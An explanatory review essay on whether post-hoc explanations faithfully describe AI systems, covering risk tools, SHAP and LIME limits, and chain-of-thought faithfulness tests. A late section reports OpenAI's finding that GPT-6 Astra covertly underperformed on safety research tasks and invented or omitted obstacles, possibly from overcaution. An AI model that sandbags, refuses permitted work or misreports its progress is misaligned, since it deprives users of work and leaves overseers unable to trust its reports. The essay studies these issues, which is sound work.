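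*Axe the X in XAI*, by Páez, suggests judging whether users have understood a model by what they can do, such as predict its output for a new case. Local explanations have not done well on this test. In one experiment that Páez cites, heat maps gave people very little help in predicting how an image classifier would label new pictures. In another, people who saw a system's rules became better at identifying the factor behind its advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations. Páez concludes that methods such as LIME show users which inputs mattered but not how they fit together, and prefers surrogates that imitate the whole model.

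Páez doubts Fleisher's main example, and Rudin's argument works best against Páez's alternative, the global surrogate. One of Páez's own examples supports Rudin. Páez presents a set of rule lists for predicting strokes as surrogates, but Letham, Rudin and two colleagues built them in 2015 as standalone prediction models. They trained the lists on the same data as the black boxes they compared them with, and the lists did about as well as some of those black boxes. A hospital that had such a list could use it instead of the black box.

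*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also defends approximate explanations on practical grounds, arguing that they can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify decisions based on AI. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy, but the claim about justification is harder to accept when the explanation is unfaithful. A shadow on the lung may be a good medical reason for treatment, but it doesn't justify believing the model if the model ignored it.

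### Sullivan's test for explanations

Sullivan accepts the comparison with science but points out that scientists also make bad idealizations. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the shortcut. Both this model and the gas law are false, so Sullivan wants a way to tell a good falsehood from a deceptive one. The SIDEs framework (short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations") does this in four steps, which can be applied to the defendant's feature list.

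Someone first has to decide what the explanation is for. A judge may want to know what drove the score, while a defendant may want to know how to get a lower one. These purposes can conflict. If age mattered most, "find a steady job" might be useful advice to the defendant, but it would leave out the main reason for the score. We assume here that the list is for the judge.

The next step, practice, is to choose and justify a type of idealization that suits the purpose. Sullivan tries minimalist idealization, the type that fits the gas law. It allows distortion only of things that make no difference to the result. By this standard, the list may leave out the missed court date only if it made no difference to the result.

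**Ideals and rules.** "Makes no difference" then has to become a test that an explanation can fail. Sullivan considers two main rules:

$$\text{Map:}\quad b(x) = e(x)\ \text{ for every } x$$

$$\text{Elimination:}\quad b(X - Y) = b(X)\ \text{ for every } Y \subset I_e$$

$b$ is the black box and $e$ is the surrogate. $X$ is all the information the tool has about the defendant, $I_e$ is the set of inputs that are irrelevant according to the explanation, and $Y$ is any subset of $I_e$. The map rule requires the surrogate to match the tool on every case. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method came close to 85 percent agreement and LIME often scored lower, so no method met the rule.

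The elimination rule is more useful to the judge because it applies to one decision at a time. Suppose the tool labels anyone scoring above 0.50 as high risk, and someone deletes the missed court date and runs the tool again. If the score drops to 0.66, the label is still high risk and the list passes. If it drops to 0.45, the missed date decided the label and the list omitted it. LIME could make this mistake if the date matters only in combination with youth and several arrests, because many of the altered copies it averages over lack either the youth or the arrests.

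Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination rule. Papenmeier and colleagues had come close when they cut tweets down to four words and found that their classifier usually gave the same label. The rule is stricter because the label must stay the same under every combination of deletions. Ten unlisted inputs have 1,023 such combinations. A computer can test them quickly, but only if it is allowed to run the tool.

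A third option is to relax either rule so that it only has to hold with some minimum probability. Sullivan thinks this could suit engineers looking for faults in a model, but not users who want the actual reason for a decision. Sullivan's distinction is a better account of what is wrong with a 90 percent explanation than Rudin's demand for certainty, because whether 90 percent is enough depends on the use.

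**Presentation.** The people who receive the explanation must be able to tell that it is an idealization. Physicists can do this with the gas law because they know which parts of it are false. Most defendants know nothing about how LIME works, and its column of numbers with plus and minus signs looks like a record of the model's calculation. An explanation can therefore pass the elimination rule and still fail this requirement.

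Sullivan finds that LIME, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and counterfactuals are all at considerable risk of failing. This assessment is based on reasoning rather than a new experiment, and it depends on holding the methods to the minimalist standard. Sullivan suggests that explanation methods might work better in combination, just as scientists sometimes use several incompatible models of the same thing, such as chemical bonds. For example, a trick that hid a model's most important input from LIME did not work against SHAP. But somebody has to decide what to believe when the methods disagree, and several explanations at once can confuse people, so combining methods may suit auditors better than judges.

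### When the size of the error is known

The gas law is safe to use largely because engineers know how wrong it is. They can compare it with the van der Waals equation, which allows for the attraction between molecules ($a$) and the space they take up ($b$). For one mole of gas the two equations are

$$P_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{RT}{V} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{vdW}} = \frac{RT}{V-b} - \frac{a}{V^2}$$

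For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, they give these pressures:

| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Error of the ideal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.985 atm | 0.981 atm | 0.4% too high |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% too high |

The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation are both approximations, but anyone with a pressure gauge can check them. The ideal gas law's error grows as the gas is compressed, so an engineer who knows the volume and temperature knows in advance whether to use it.

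LIME's measure of local fit would help a judge know the same about the defendant's feature list, but a good fit does not show that the reasons are right. The judge also needs a visible feature of the case that, like volume, predicts how bad the explanation will be. One candidate is closeness to the line between two outputs, where Garrett and Rudin claim explanations tend to fail. If the maker tested thousands of explanations and found that 98 percent passed the elimination rule when the score was far from the cut-off, but only 70 percent when it was close, the court could print the relevant figure beside each explanation.

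Black boxes can be tested this way, but only with access to the tool, which a defendant facing a secret formula doesn't have. Páez quotes a 2019 complaint by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter that researchers in the field generally avoid testing their approximations and working out where they apply. Until someone does that work for a particular tool, a judge who relies on a feature list is like an engineer who uses the gas law without knowing the pressure range in which it holds.

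The comparison with science has another weakness. *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, defends post-hoc explanations in research as long as scientists test the explanations and state their limits. It excludes methods that do no better than picking inputs at random. In a laboratory, an unfaithful explanation may suggest a false hypothesis, which the next experiment can correct. A judge at a sentencing hearing uses the explanation once, with no later experiment to correct it, and if it is misleading, nobody may ever find out.

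### Trust through validation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients had good reason to take either drug, because experience and trials showed that it helped. The ethicist Alex John London, whom Sullivan lists among those who would judge models by their reliability, argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged the same way.

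London's best evidence comes from treatments that had convincing explanations but hurt patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it didn't. Researchers widely expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer stopped early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. In both cases, only testing exposed the mistake. London concludes that it is a "lethal prejudice" to choose a simpler model over a more accurate one without assurance of some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

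That argument doesn't apply where a glass box is equally accurate, as seems to be the case for risk scores. Even where the black box is more accurate, it helps patients only if doctors use it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to London that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. This gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system, whether or not the preference is wise.

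Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a more general case for testing. For Shen, trusting a model means expecting it to meet a specific standard on a specific kind of case, such as being wrong about no more than one in ten defendants in a particular county. Shen calls this a contract, and measures trustworthiness as the probability that the model will fulfil it, given all the evidence about how the model behaves. Anyone who can run the model on whatever cases they like can collect that evidence without seeing inside the model. Seeing inside is also not enough for a complex model, since programmers who have read every line of a program still test it.

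Shen's conclusion that interpretability is "not necessary" for trust follows almost directly from defining trust as a prediction about behaviour. People who think trust also depends on having acceptable reasons will reject that definition. Shen ranks access to a model in four levels: not knowing it exists, knowing of it but barely being able to run it, being able to run it at will, and being able to see inside it. For Shen, the third level is what matters for trust. A company that sells a risk score has that access, but a defendant who receives one printed score does not. Shen's view would therefore require makers of secret tools to let outsiders run them, even if the makers could keep the formula to themselves.

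In a 2021 paper on medical AI, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma call their version of the view computational reliabilism. On their account, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it usually gives correct results. Evidence that it does can come from validation, checks that small changes do not upset the system, its track record and expert judgment. They distinguish believing a result from acting on it, so a reliable system may justify the belief that a patient has a tumour, but deciding whether to operate still requires deliberation about what is good for the patient.

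### The PCAST standard for forensic comparison

American forensic science faced the same problem before AI became common in the field. An examiner who compares two fingerprints by eye can point to matching ridges but cannot fully describe how the similarities add up to a conclusion. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) treated such examiners as black boxes. It asked for studies in which many examiners judge pairs of samples whose sources the researchers know, so that courts can learn how often examiners declare a match between samples from different people. The council would not accept long experience or good professional practice as a substitute for these error rates. It also wanted evidence that the examiner in a given case was capable of applying the method and had applied it properly in that case.

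The council relied on two fingerprint studies. In one by the FBI, examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600. The council reported that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306, because a study of that size could have found too few errors by chance. A study in Miami-Dade, Florida, suggested a rate as high as 1 in 18, although some of its errors may have been clerical. Many jurors would have guessed a rate close to zero.

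The arithmetic of these limits also applies to AI. If a face-matching system makes no errors in $n$ tests, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with that record is the solution to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or roughly $p = 3/n$. Three hundred tests without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an error. A court therefore learns very little from a vendor's report that a system has never been wrong unless it also knows the number of tests. How judges must treat such figures depends on the rules of evidence.

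The PCAST approach is attractive because it holds people and machines to the same standard. Oh notes that human experts also give reasons after the fact, and that studies tracking experts' attention often found a mismatch with the reasoning they reported. If courts accept a fingerprint examiner whose account of a match may be a reconstruction, it seems odd to reject software with a lower measured error rate because its explanation is a reconstruction.

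### What testing leaves out

A tool's error rate can differ greatly between groups, even when its overall error rate is low. The risk tool that is right about nine in ten defendants over 40 and six in ten under 25 would have an overall accuracy of 84 percent if four fifths of its test cases came from the older group and the rest from the younger. A judge who applied that figure to a 23-year-old would trust the tool far too much. Reporting results by group would help, but results for small groups are imprecise. If only 40 people in the test data shared this defendant's age, record and employment, and the tool was right about 24 of them, its true accuracy for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent.

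More testing, even with results broken down by group, won't reveal a clerk's typing error in this defendant's record. A faithful explanation might reveal it by showing the wrong number of arrests, but an unfaithful one might leave the arrests out.

Developers can also test a model on the wrong cases. Shen describes developers who tested early medical models at one hospital and wrongly expected them to work as well at another, and recommends pessimism about any model until someone has tested it on the cases it will face. Páez thinks this problem is serious enough that reliability alone cannot justify trust, because a model may have learned patterns that held in past data but will not hold in future. To find out whether it has, someone must understand the model at least in part. Shen comes close to agreeing, granting that interpretability helps when people cannot say in advance exactly what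 they want a model to do, or when test data are scarce.

Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. London argues that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed care. London proposes validating a model for one task and forbidding its use for others.

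But the network would have passed an accuracy test on those records. Somebody had to notice the asthma pattern to know that the restriction was needed. The same could happen in court. Suppose a county gives weekly check-ins to defendants who miss a court date, and the check-ins keep many of them from being rearrested. A tool trained on the county's records may learn that a missed date lowers risk, and it will score well on other records from the same county. If judges then use the score to decide who gets check-ins, they will withdraw the check-ins from the people who were benefiting from them. A trial that compared outcomes with and without the tool could catch this, and London wants such trials before hospitals deploy AI. So testing can address the problem, but it takes a much more expensive test than most people have in mind when they quote an accuracy figure.

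The comparison with drugs is weakest when a person is entitled to reasons for a decision. A patient and a doctor want the same thing, and the patient can refuse a drug if the odds look bad, whereas a defendant cannot refuse a risk score and may oppose the outcome the state wants. Páez points out that a record of accurate predictions does not help anyone decide who is responsible when a particular decision causes harm. Fleisher, who defends approximations, concedes that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom are owed an explanation that names what really drove the decision. A feature list that attributes a score to prior arrests when it came mostly from age may still help an engineer understand the tool, but it does not give the defendant that explanation.

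One could reply that the judge, not the tool, owes the defendant reasons. A judge who detains someone, citing three arrests and a missed court date, gives reasons the defendant can dispute, whatever the tool computed. This reply works only if the judge would have reached the same decision without the score. Otherwise, part of the real reason is still hidden in the tool's computation.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that neither accuracy figures nor explanations of single decisions are enough for doctors, and propose "institutional explanations". These cover why it makes sense for a professional to rely on a particular system in a particular setting, including what its designers assumed, how they measured its accuracy and who checks for failures. In a court, such an explanation would have to include the error rate for people like the defendant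 and the known limits of any feature list, so it would draw on both replies to Rudin.

### The disputed questions

These writers disagree with Rudin less than their titles suggest. None of them thinks that post-hoc explanations are perfectly faithful, and Garrett and Rudin demand validation as firmly as Shen does. Part of what remains is a moral disagreement about whether people are owed the true reasons for a decision even when a less transparent system would make fewer mistakes, and no experiment will settle that. Evidence could answer the other questions:

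1. For a given task, how much more accurate is the best black box than the best interpretable model? London's warning about lost accuracy matters only if there is a gap, and Rudin's remedy is cheap only if there is none.
2. Can anyone predict which explanations will be unfaithful? If a visible feature of the case, such as a score close to the cut-off, reliably signals trouble, explanations could come with error ranges as the gas law does. If failures are unpredictable, Rudin's doubt extends to every explanation.
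3. Do people use a warning about an explanation's limits? Páez and Sullivan both depend on users knowing that they have an approximation. Perhaps judges and doctors will read the warning and then treat the explanation as the truth anyway.
4. Do people with an approximate explanation catch more of a system's mistakes than people who have only its error rates? Hatherley and colleagues expect explanations to improve joint accuracy. If error rates alone do as well, the explanation adds nothing to safety.
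5. How often does looking at a model's reasons expose a fault that validation missed? The asthma case is one example. If such cases are common, tests of performance are not enough, and if they are rare, Shen's emphasis on testing is sound.
6. When people find out that an explanation was unfaithful, do they lose trust in a system whose measured accuracy has not changed? Rudin and Páez both expect unfaithful explanations to damage trust in the model. On Shen's account they should matter only as far as they give evidence about how the model will behave.

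## How faithful explanations are in practice

No single figure exists for how often explanations misdescribe AI systems. Measuring this directly would require comparing each explanation with the model's actual reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that these reasons are usually unavailable for the black boxes people want explained. Researchers can build artificial models whose reasons they know, but a method that explains those models well may do worse on a real risk tool. For real systems, they use indirect tests, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

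### Three tests of fidelity

One test removes the inputs that an explanation lists as important and checks whether the output changes. For the 23-year-old defendant, whose feature list puts prior arrests first, this means setting the arrests to zero and running the risk tool again. If the score fell from 0.70 to 0.45, the arrests did affect it. The opposite test, which resembles Sullivan's elimination rule, keeps the arrests, replaces everything else with values from randomly chosen defendants, and counts how often the tool still labels the defendant high-risk.

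The same explanation can pass the keeping test and fail the removal test, or the reverse. Suppose the tool rates people as high risk if they have either three arrests or a missed court date, and this defendant has both. An explanation that names only the arrests fails the removal test, because the rating stays high without them. It passes the keeping test, because three arrests are enough for a high rating. If the tool instead requires both conditions, the explanation passes the removal test and fails the keeping test. In both cases the explanation names a real part of the rule, but neither test alone shows how the parts combine.

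Both tests also run the tool on made-up defendants. A defendant with a missed court date and no arrests is close to impossible, so the score for such a record may reveal little about how the tool treats real people. Krishna and colleagues mention a remedy called Remove and Retrain, in which researchers retrain the model without the supposedly important inputs. If the new model is just as accurate, those inputs probably weren't important. But the new model may have learned to use a substitute, such as charges instead of arrests, and it isn't the model that scored the defendant. The method also requires access that users of a commercial tool rarely have.

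The remaining test compares a surrogate's outputs with the model's over many cases. It is easy to run, and the results often look good. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports average fidelity above 85 percent for the local explanations tested. When SHAP, the method based on Shapley values, used every input, it matched the models so well that the study found no difference in fidelity between any groups of people. SHAP's numbers always add up to the model's output, so this match is guaranteed and cannot show whether the individual numbers are informative.

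### What feature lists cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this weakness can be total. SHAP divides up the gap between one person's score and the average score:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_p = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the defendant's score, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is the average score in a comparison group, and $\phi_j$ is the number the list gives input $j$. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method with this property complete. Their theorem covers complete methods that are also linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate contributions, one per input, each input gets the number it would have received by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

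To see the problem, imagine two tools that use only age:

| | Score at 22 | Score at 23 | Score at 24 | Average over all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool A** | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| **Tool B** | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Both tools give the defendant a score of 0.70, which is 0.20 above average, so SHAP assigns age +0.20 for both. But being a year older would lower tool A's score and raise tool B's. If a tool's score at 23 equaled the average, SHAP would assign age zero, even if the score changed sharply at 24.

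Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour a user might want to tell apart, provided the family of possible models is rich enough, as neural networks are. Whatever rule the user applies to the numbers, in the worst case

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, and the user can't be sure of doing better than that.

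The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't prove that any particular SHAP list is misleading. To test ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input, then checked by changing the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images no method was much better than chance.

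People do draw these inferences when the stakes are high. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results. The values may have been correct as a way of dividing up a difference from the average, which is what SHAP calculates, but they don't support that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. A defence lawyer would therefore have to test a counterfactual on the tool itself rather than infer it from a SHAP list.

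Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) showed that a standard feature list can fail even for extremely simple functions if they contain one group of correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) then gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order) at once. For example, arrests and convictions tend to rise together, so a developer who trains a tool twice may get one version that relies mostly on arrests and another, equally accurate, that relies mostly on convictions. A ranking that has to put one above the other must either change between versions or be wrong about one of them. One alternative is to report a single number for "criminal record" instead of ranking the two, which is close to what *Sum-of-Parts* proposes.

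### When explanation methods disagree

Someone who cannot test an explanation directly might run a second explanation method on the same case and check whether the reasons match. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often found disagreements between them. They expected the methods to agree on the top inputs and on their order and signs, but not on the exact numbers.

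Krishna and colleagues turned those expectations into measures. Suppose LIME's top three inputs for a defendant are prior arrests, age and time in jail, while SHAP's are prior arrests, sex and age. Two of the three inputs are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only prior arrests has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

Researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets, one of which held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores. For a neural network that imitated COMPAS's high and low labels, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings of those facts that ran in opposite directions for at least several defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. By most measures of rank, pairs of methods agreed on less than a tenth of the top eleven words. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs,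 with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation), but they ranked only a few large regions of each picture. Two methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

These figures are not rates of unfaithfulness, because two methods can disagree while both are right about different things. Some pairs disagreed strongly even about logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can read directly. One method measures how sharply the output responds to an input, and another multiplies that response by the input's value. If a tool responds strongly to each arrest, the first method will rate arrests as important, while the second will give them a value of zero for a defendant who has none. Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are faithful either, since two methods can make the same mistake. But disagreement does show that a judge who sees one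 list labelled "reasons for the score" could easily have seen another.

Experts also chose between conflicting explanations in worrying ways. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of COMPAS explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were that one method was newer or had better theory. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. Of the 14 who had met the problem at work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

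### Fidelity for different groups of people

An average fidelity figure can hide the people for whom explanations are worst. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this in data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants. They trained black boxes on each dataset, explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate, and calculated fidelity separately by sex or race. For LIME explanations of a neural network, the gaps in percentage points were:

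| Data | Groups | Worst group compared with the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law students passing the bar | Race | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Deaths in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The 21-point gap that MIT News' *In bias we trust?* and others repeat comes from data on law students. Among defendants, the gap was 2.4 points, or about 24 more mismatched explanations per thousand people in the worse-served group. That group was not always the minority, and in the income data the figures imply that it made up about two thirds of the people. The gaps also grew when explanations used fewer inputs, as explanations for busy people usually do.

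Even a small gap matters to a defendant, who can't choose another tool and may have only one hearing at which to challenge the score. If the explanation gives the wrong factor, the lawyer may spend that hearing disputing something that barely affected the score. If this happens more often to defendants of one race, they have a worse chance of getting mistakes corrected, even if the tool's scores are equally accurate for everyone.

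Unequal fidelity can also hide bias in the tool. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that a surrogate's error in measuring the gap between two groups' rates of high-risk labels equals the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Suppose the tool labels 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another as high risk, while the surrogate labels 52 and 45 percent. The surrogate is 8 points too low for the first group and 5 too high for the second, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 7. A defendant who used the surrogate to argue that the tool was biased would understate the gap by 13 points.

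The effect of these gaps on decisions is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who relied on explanations with different fidelity for men and women. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who didn't work on the study, told MIT News that the resulting difference in decision quality was around one percentage point, and that such small differences add up over a lifetime. But the simulation assumed the officer would respond to explanations as people had in experiments on a different task, so it can't show what real officers or judges would do.

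Training the explanations to do better on cases they had got wrong reduced the gaps in three of the datasets but not in the reoffending data. Even equal fidelity might not be enough. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that groups also need an equal ability to understand explanations and act on them. They also argue that nobody can establish from records whether explanations are fair without making assumptions about what causes what. A vendor's table of fidelity by race would therefore be useful to a court but wouldn't establish whether the explanations were fair.

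### Reasons written by language models

When a language model writes that "the defendant's youth suggests an elevated risk", there is no number to compare with the model's calculation. Researchers therefore plant a cause and see whether the model's stated reasons include it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer:

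1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers in which the model acknowledges the hint. The best-known figures come from a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Young, the study found a rate of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Even when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

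Models acknowledged hints much more often in Young's study, at 70 percent overall, with rates ranging from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 percent in Anthropic's to 75 percent in Young's, so the higher rates don't show that models became more faithful in a year. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's increase to more obvious hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgment.

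The definition alone makes a large difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had different judges assess the same 10,276 switched answers. One was a keyword search backed by a panel of three language models, and another was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to count a hint only if the answer depended on it. These are the shares they rated as faithful:

| Planted hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
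|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97% | 54% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 69% | 36% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 60% | 70% |
| The answer that the grading software expects | 81% | 78% |
| A stolen answer key | 88% | 79% |
| **All hints** | **83%** | **70%** |

A model might write that the professor favours C and that it will work the problem out independently, then reach C by a doubtful calculation. The keyword search would count this as faithful because the professor appears in the text, but a stricter judge would not. The choice of judge also changed which model ranked first. Faithfulness rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same judge and hints.

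The strict figures suggest that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure. That is a concern for courts, where case files contain many other people's opinions. A model that summarises evidence might follow a detective's stated view of who is guilty but cite only the evidence in its explanation. None of the hints in these experiments was a detective's opinion, but one was a professor's opinion, which is similar.

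Using a simple keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A doctor or judge who reads only the final answer may therefore miss a cause that the model had stated in its chain of thought.

### What planted hints leave out

Young counted only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a rate of 70 percent doesn't mean that 30 percent of all a model's explanations are false. In about one in ten of all the runs with a written hint, the model switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Nobody checked the explanations in the other runs, and they may have been unfaithful about something else. A model may also switch answers because it was unsure and any change to the prompt would have changed its answer. *CRoS*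 (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model first answers correctly, and by making them open-ended so that the model is less likely to give the hinted answer by chance.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints. For instance, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer to two opposite questions and changed its argument to justify each. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not fully faithful. Faithfulness also depends on the situation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that it varies with how a cue reaches the model, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. When the model can answer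 without it, the reasoning may continue long after the answer is fixed. So a written calculation of a drug dose may deserve more confidence than a written justification for a quick judgment about a person's character.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a more basic criticism, that these tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. A model that mentioned every hint would pass even if the rest of its reasoning was inaccurate, so the tests are better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

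*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the model tended to be more uncertain about answers with less faithful reasoning, so developers may be able to use uncertainty as a warning sign that an explanation is unfaithful. The finding fits Garrett and Rudin's claim that explanations fail on difficult cases. The paper also found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. If that holds for medical and legal systems, knowing that an explanation is unfaithful would not by itself help much in judging whether the answer is right.

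### A model that invented obstacles

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report about its own model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had noticed that the model abandoned working solutions to safety problems and attributed this to obstacles that "either did not exist or that it had caused itself" (quoted from the report by the newsletter thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). The claim of a non-existent obstacle is factually incorrect, and it is also unfaithful if the model stopped for some other reason.

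To test for another reason, OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable, but only the names, comments and documentation differed, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. This is the planted-hint method on a larger scale, since the apparent purpose of the task is the only thing that could explain the gap.

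The model's private reasoning seldom revealed the cause. After OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs whose reasoning contained an explicit intention to hold back covertly, the gap was still 4.7 points. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also excluded runs with even a brief ethical doubt. The simplest explanation is that the model was overcautious about work that seemed risky, and OpenAI found no evidence of a plan to obstruct safety research. The false reasons are less sinister if so, but they are still just as hard to detect. One researcher made no progress for days until another model took over the task.

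The problem was rare in everyday use. IT之家 reports that the model's reasoning showed a decision to give less help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. These counts miss any case where the model didn't write down the decision. OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to OpenAI safety documentation cited in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Users can't investigate an omitted obstacle as they could an invented one, because the report doesn't mention it.

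## Experiments in which wrong explanations lowered trust

Rudin and Páez both expect unfaithful explanations to damage users' trust in a model. Experiments support this mainly for explanations that look wrong, because participants could judge only how plausible an explanation seemed. Losing confidence in an explanation also differs from losing confidence in the system, since an accurate system can come with a useless explanation.

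### Random words on tweets

The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues is the most direct test, because it varied the fidelity of the explanations separately from the accuracy of the model. They recruited 327 people online and kept 286 valid responses. Participants played the administrator of a company's social media page and labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive. They then labelled the same tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's labels beside them. This let the researchers see who had changed their mind.

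There were three classifiers. The best was a neural network that was right 97 percent of the time. The second added up positive and negative words and was right 76 percent of the time, because the researchers had deliberately coarsened its weights. The third was the neural network again, trained on reversed labels, and it was right only 3 percent of the time. Each classifier came with no explanation, with four highlighted words that had strongly influenced its decision, or with four random words. That made nine conditions with about 32 people in each. Average self-reported trust, on a five-point scale, was:

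| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97%** | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| **76%** | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| **3%** | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With the 76 percent classifier, random words lowered trust by 0.4 points, a sizeable drop given that scores within a condition typically varied by about 0.5. Participants who saw random words also rated their understanding of the system at 2.9, compared with 3.8 for those who saw faithful words. All three conditions used the same classifier, so the drop in trust was not due to a difference in accuracy.

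With the 97 percent classifier, highlighting faithful words lowered trust as much as highlighting random ones. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to reason as they do and feel deceived when it highlights words with only a statistical link to offensive tweets. If so, participants were responding to how strange the explanation looked, which can happen even when the explanation is faithful.

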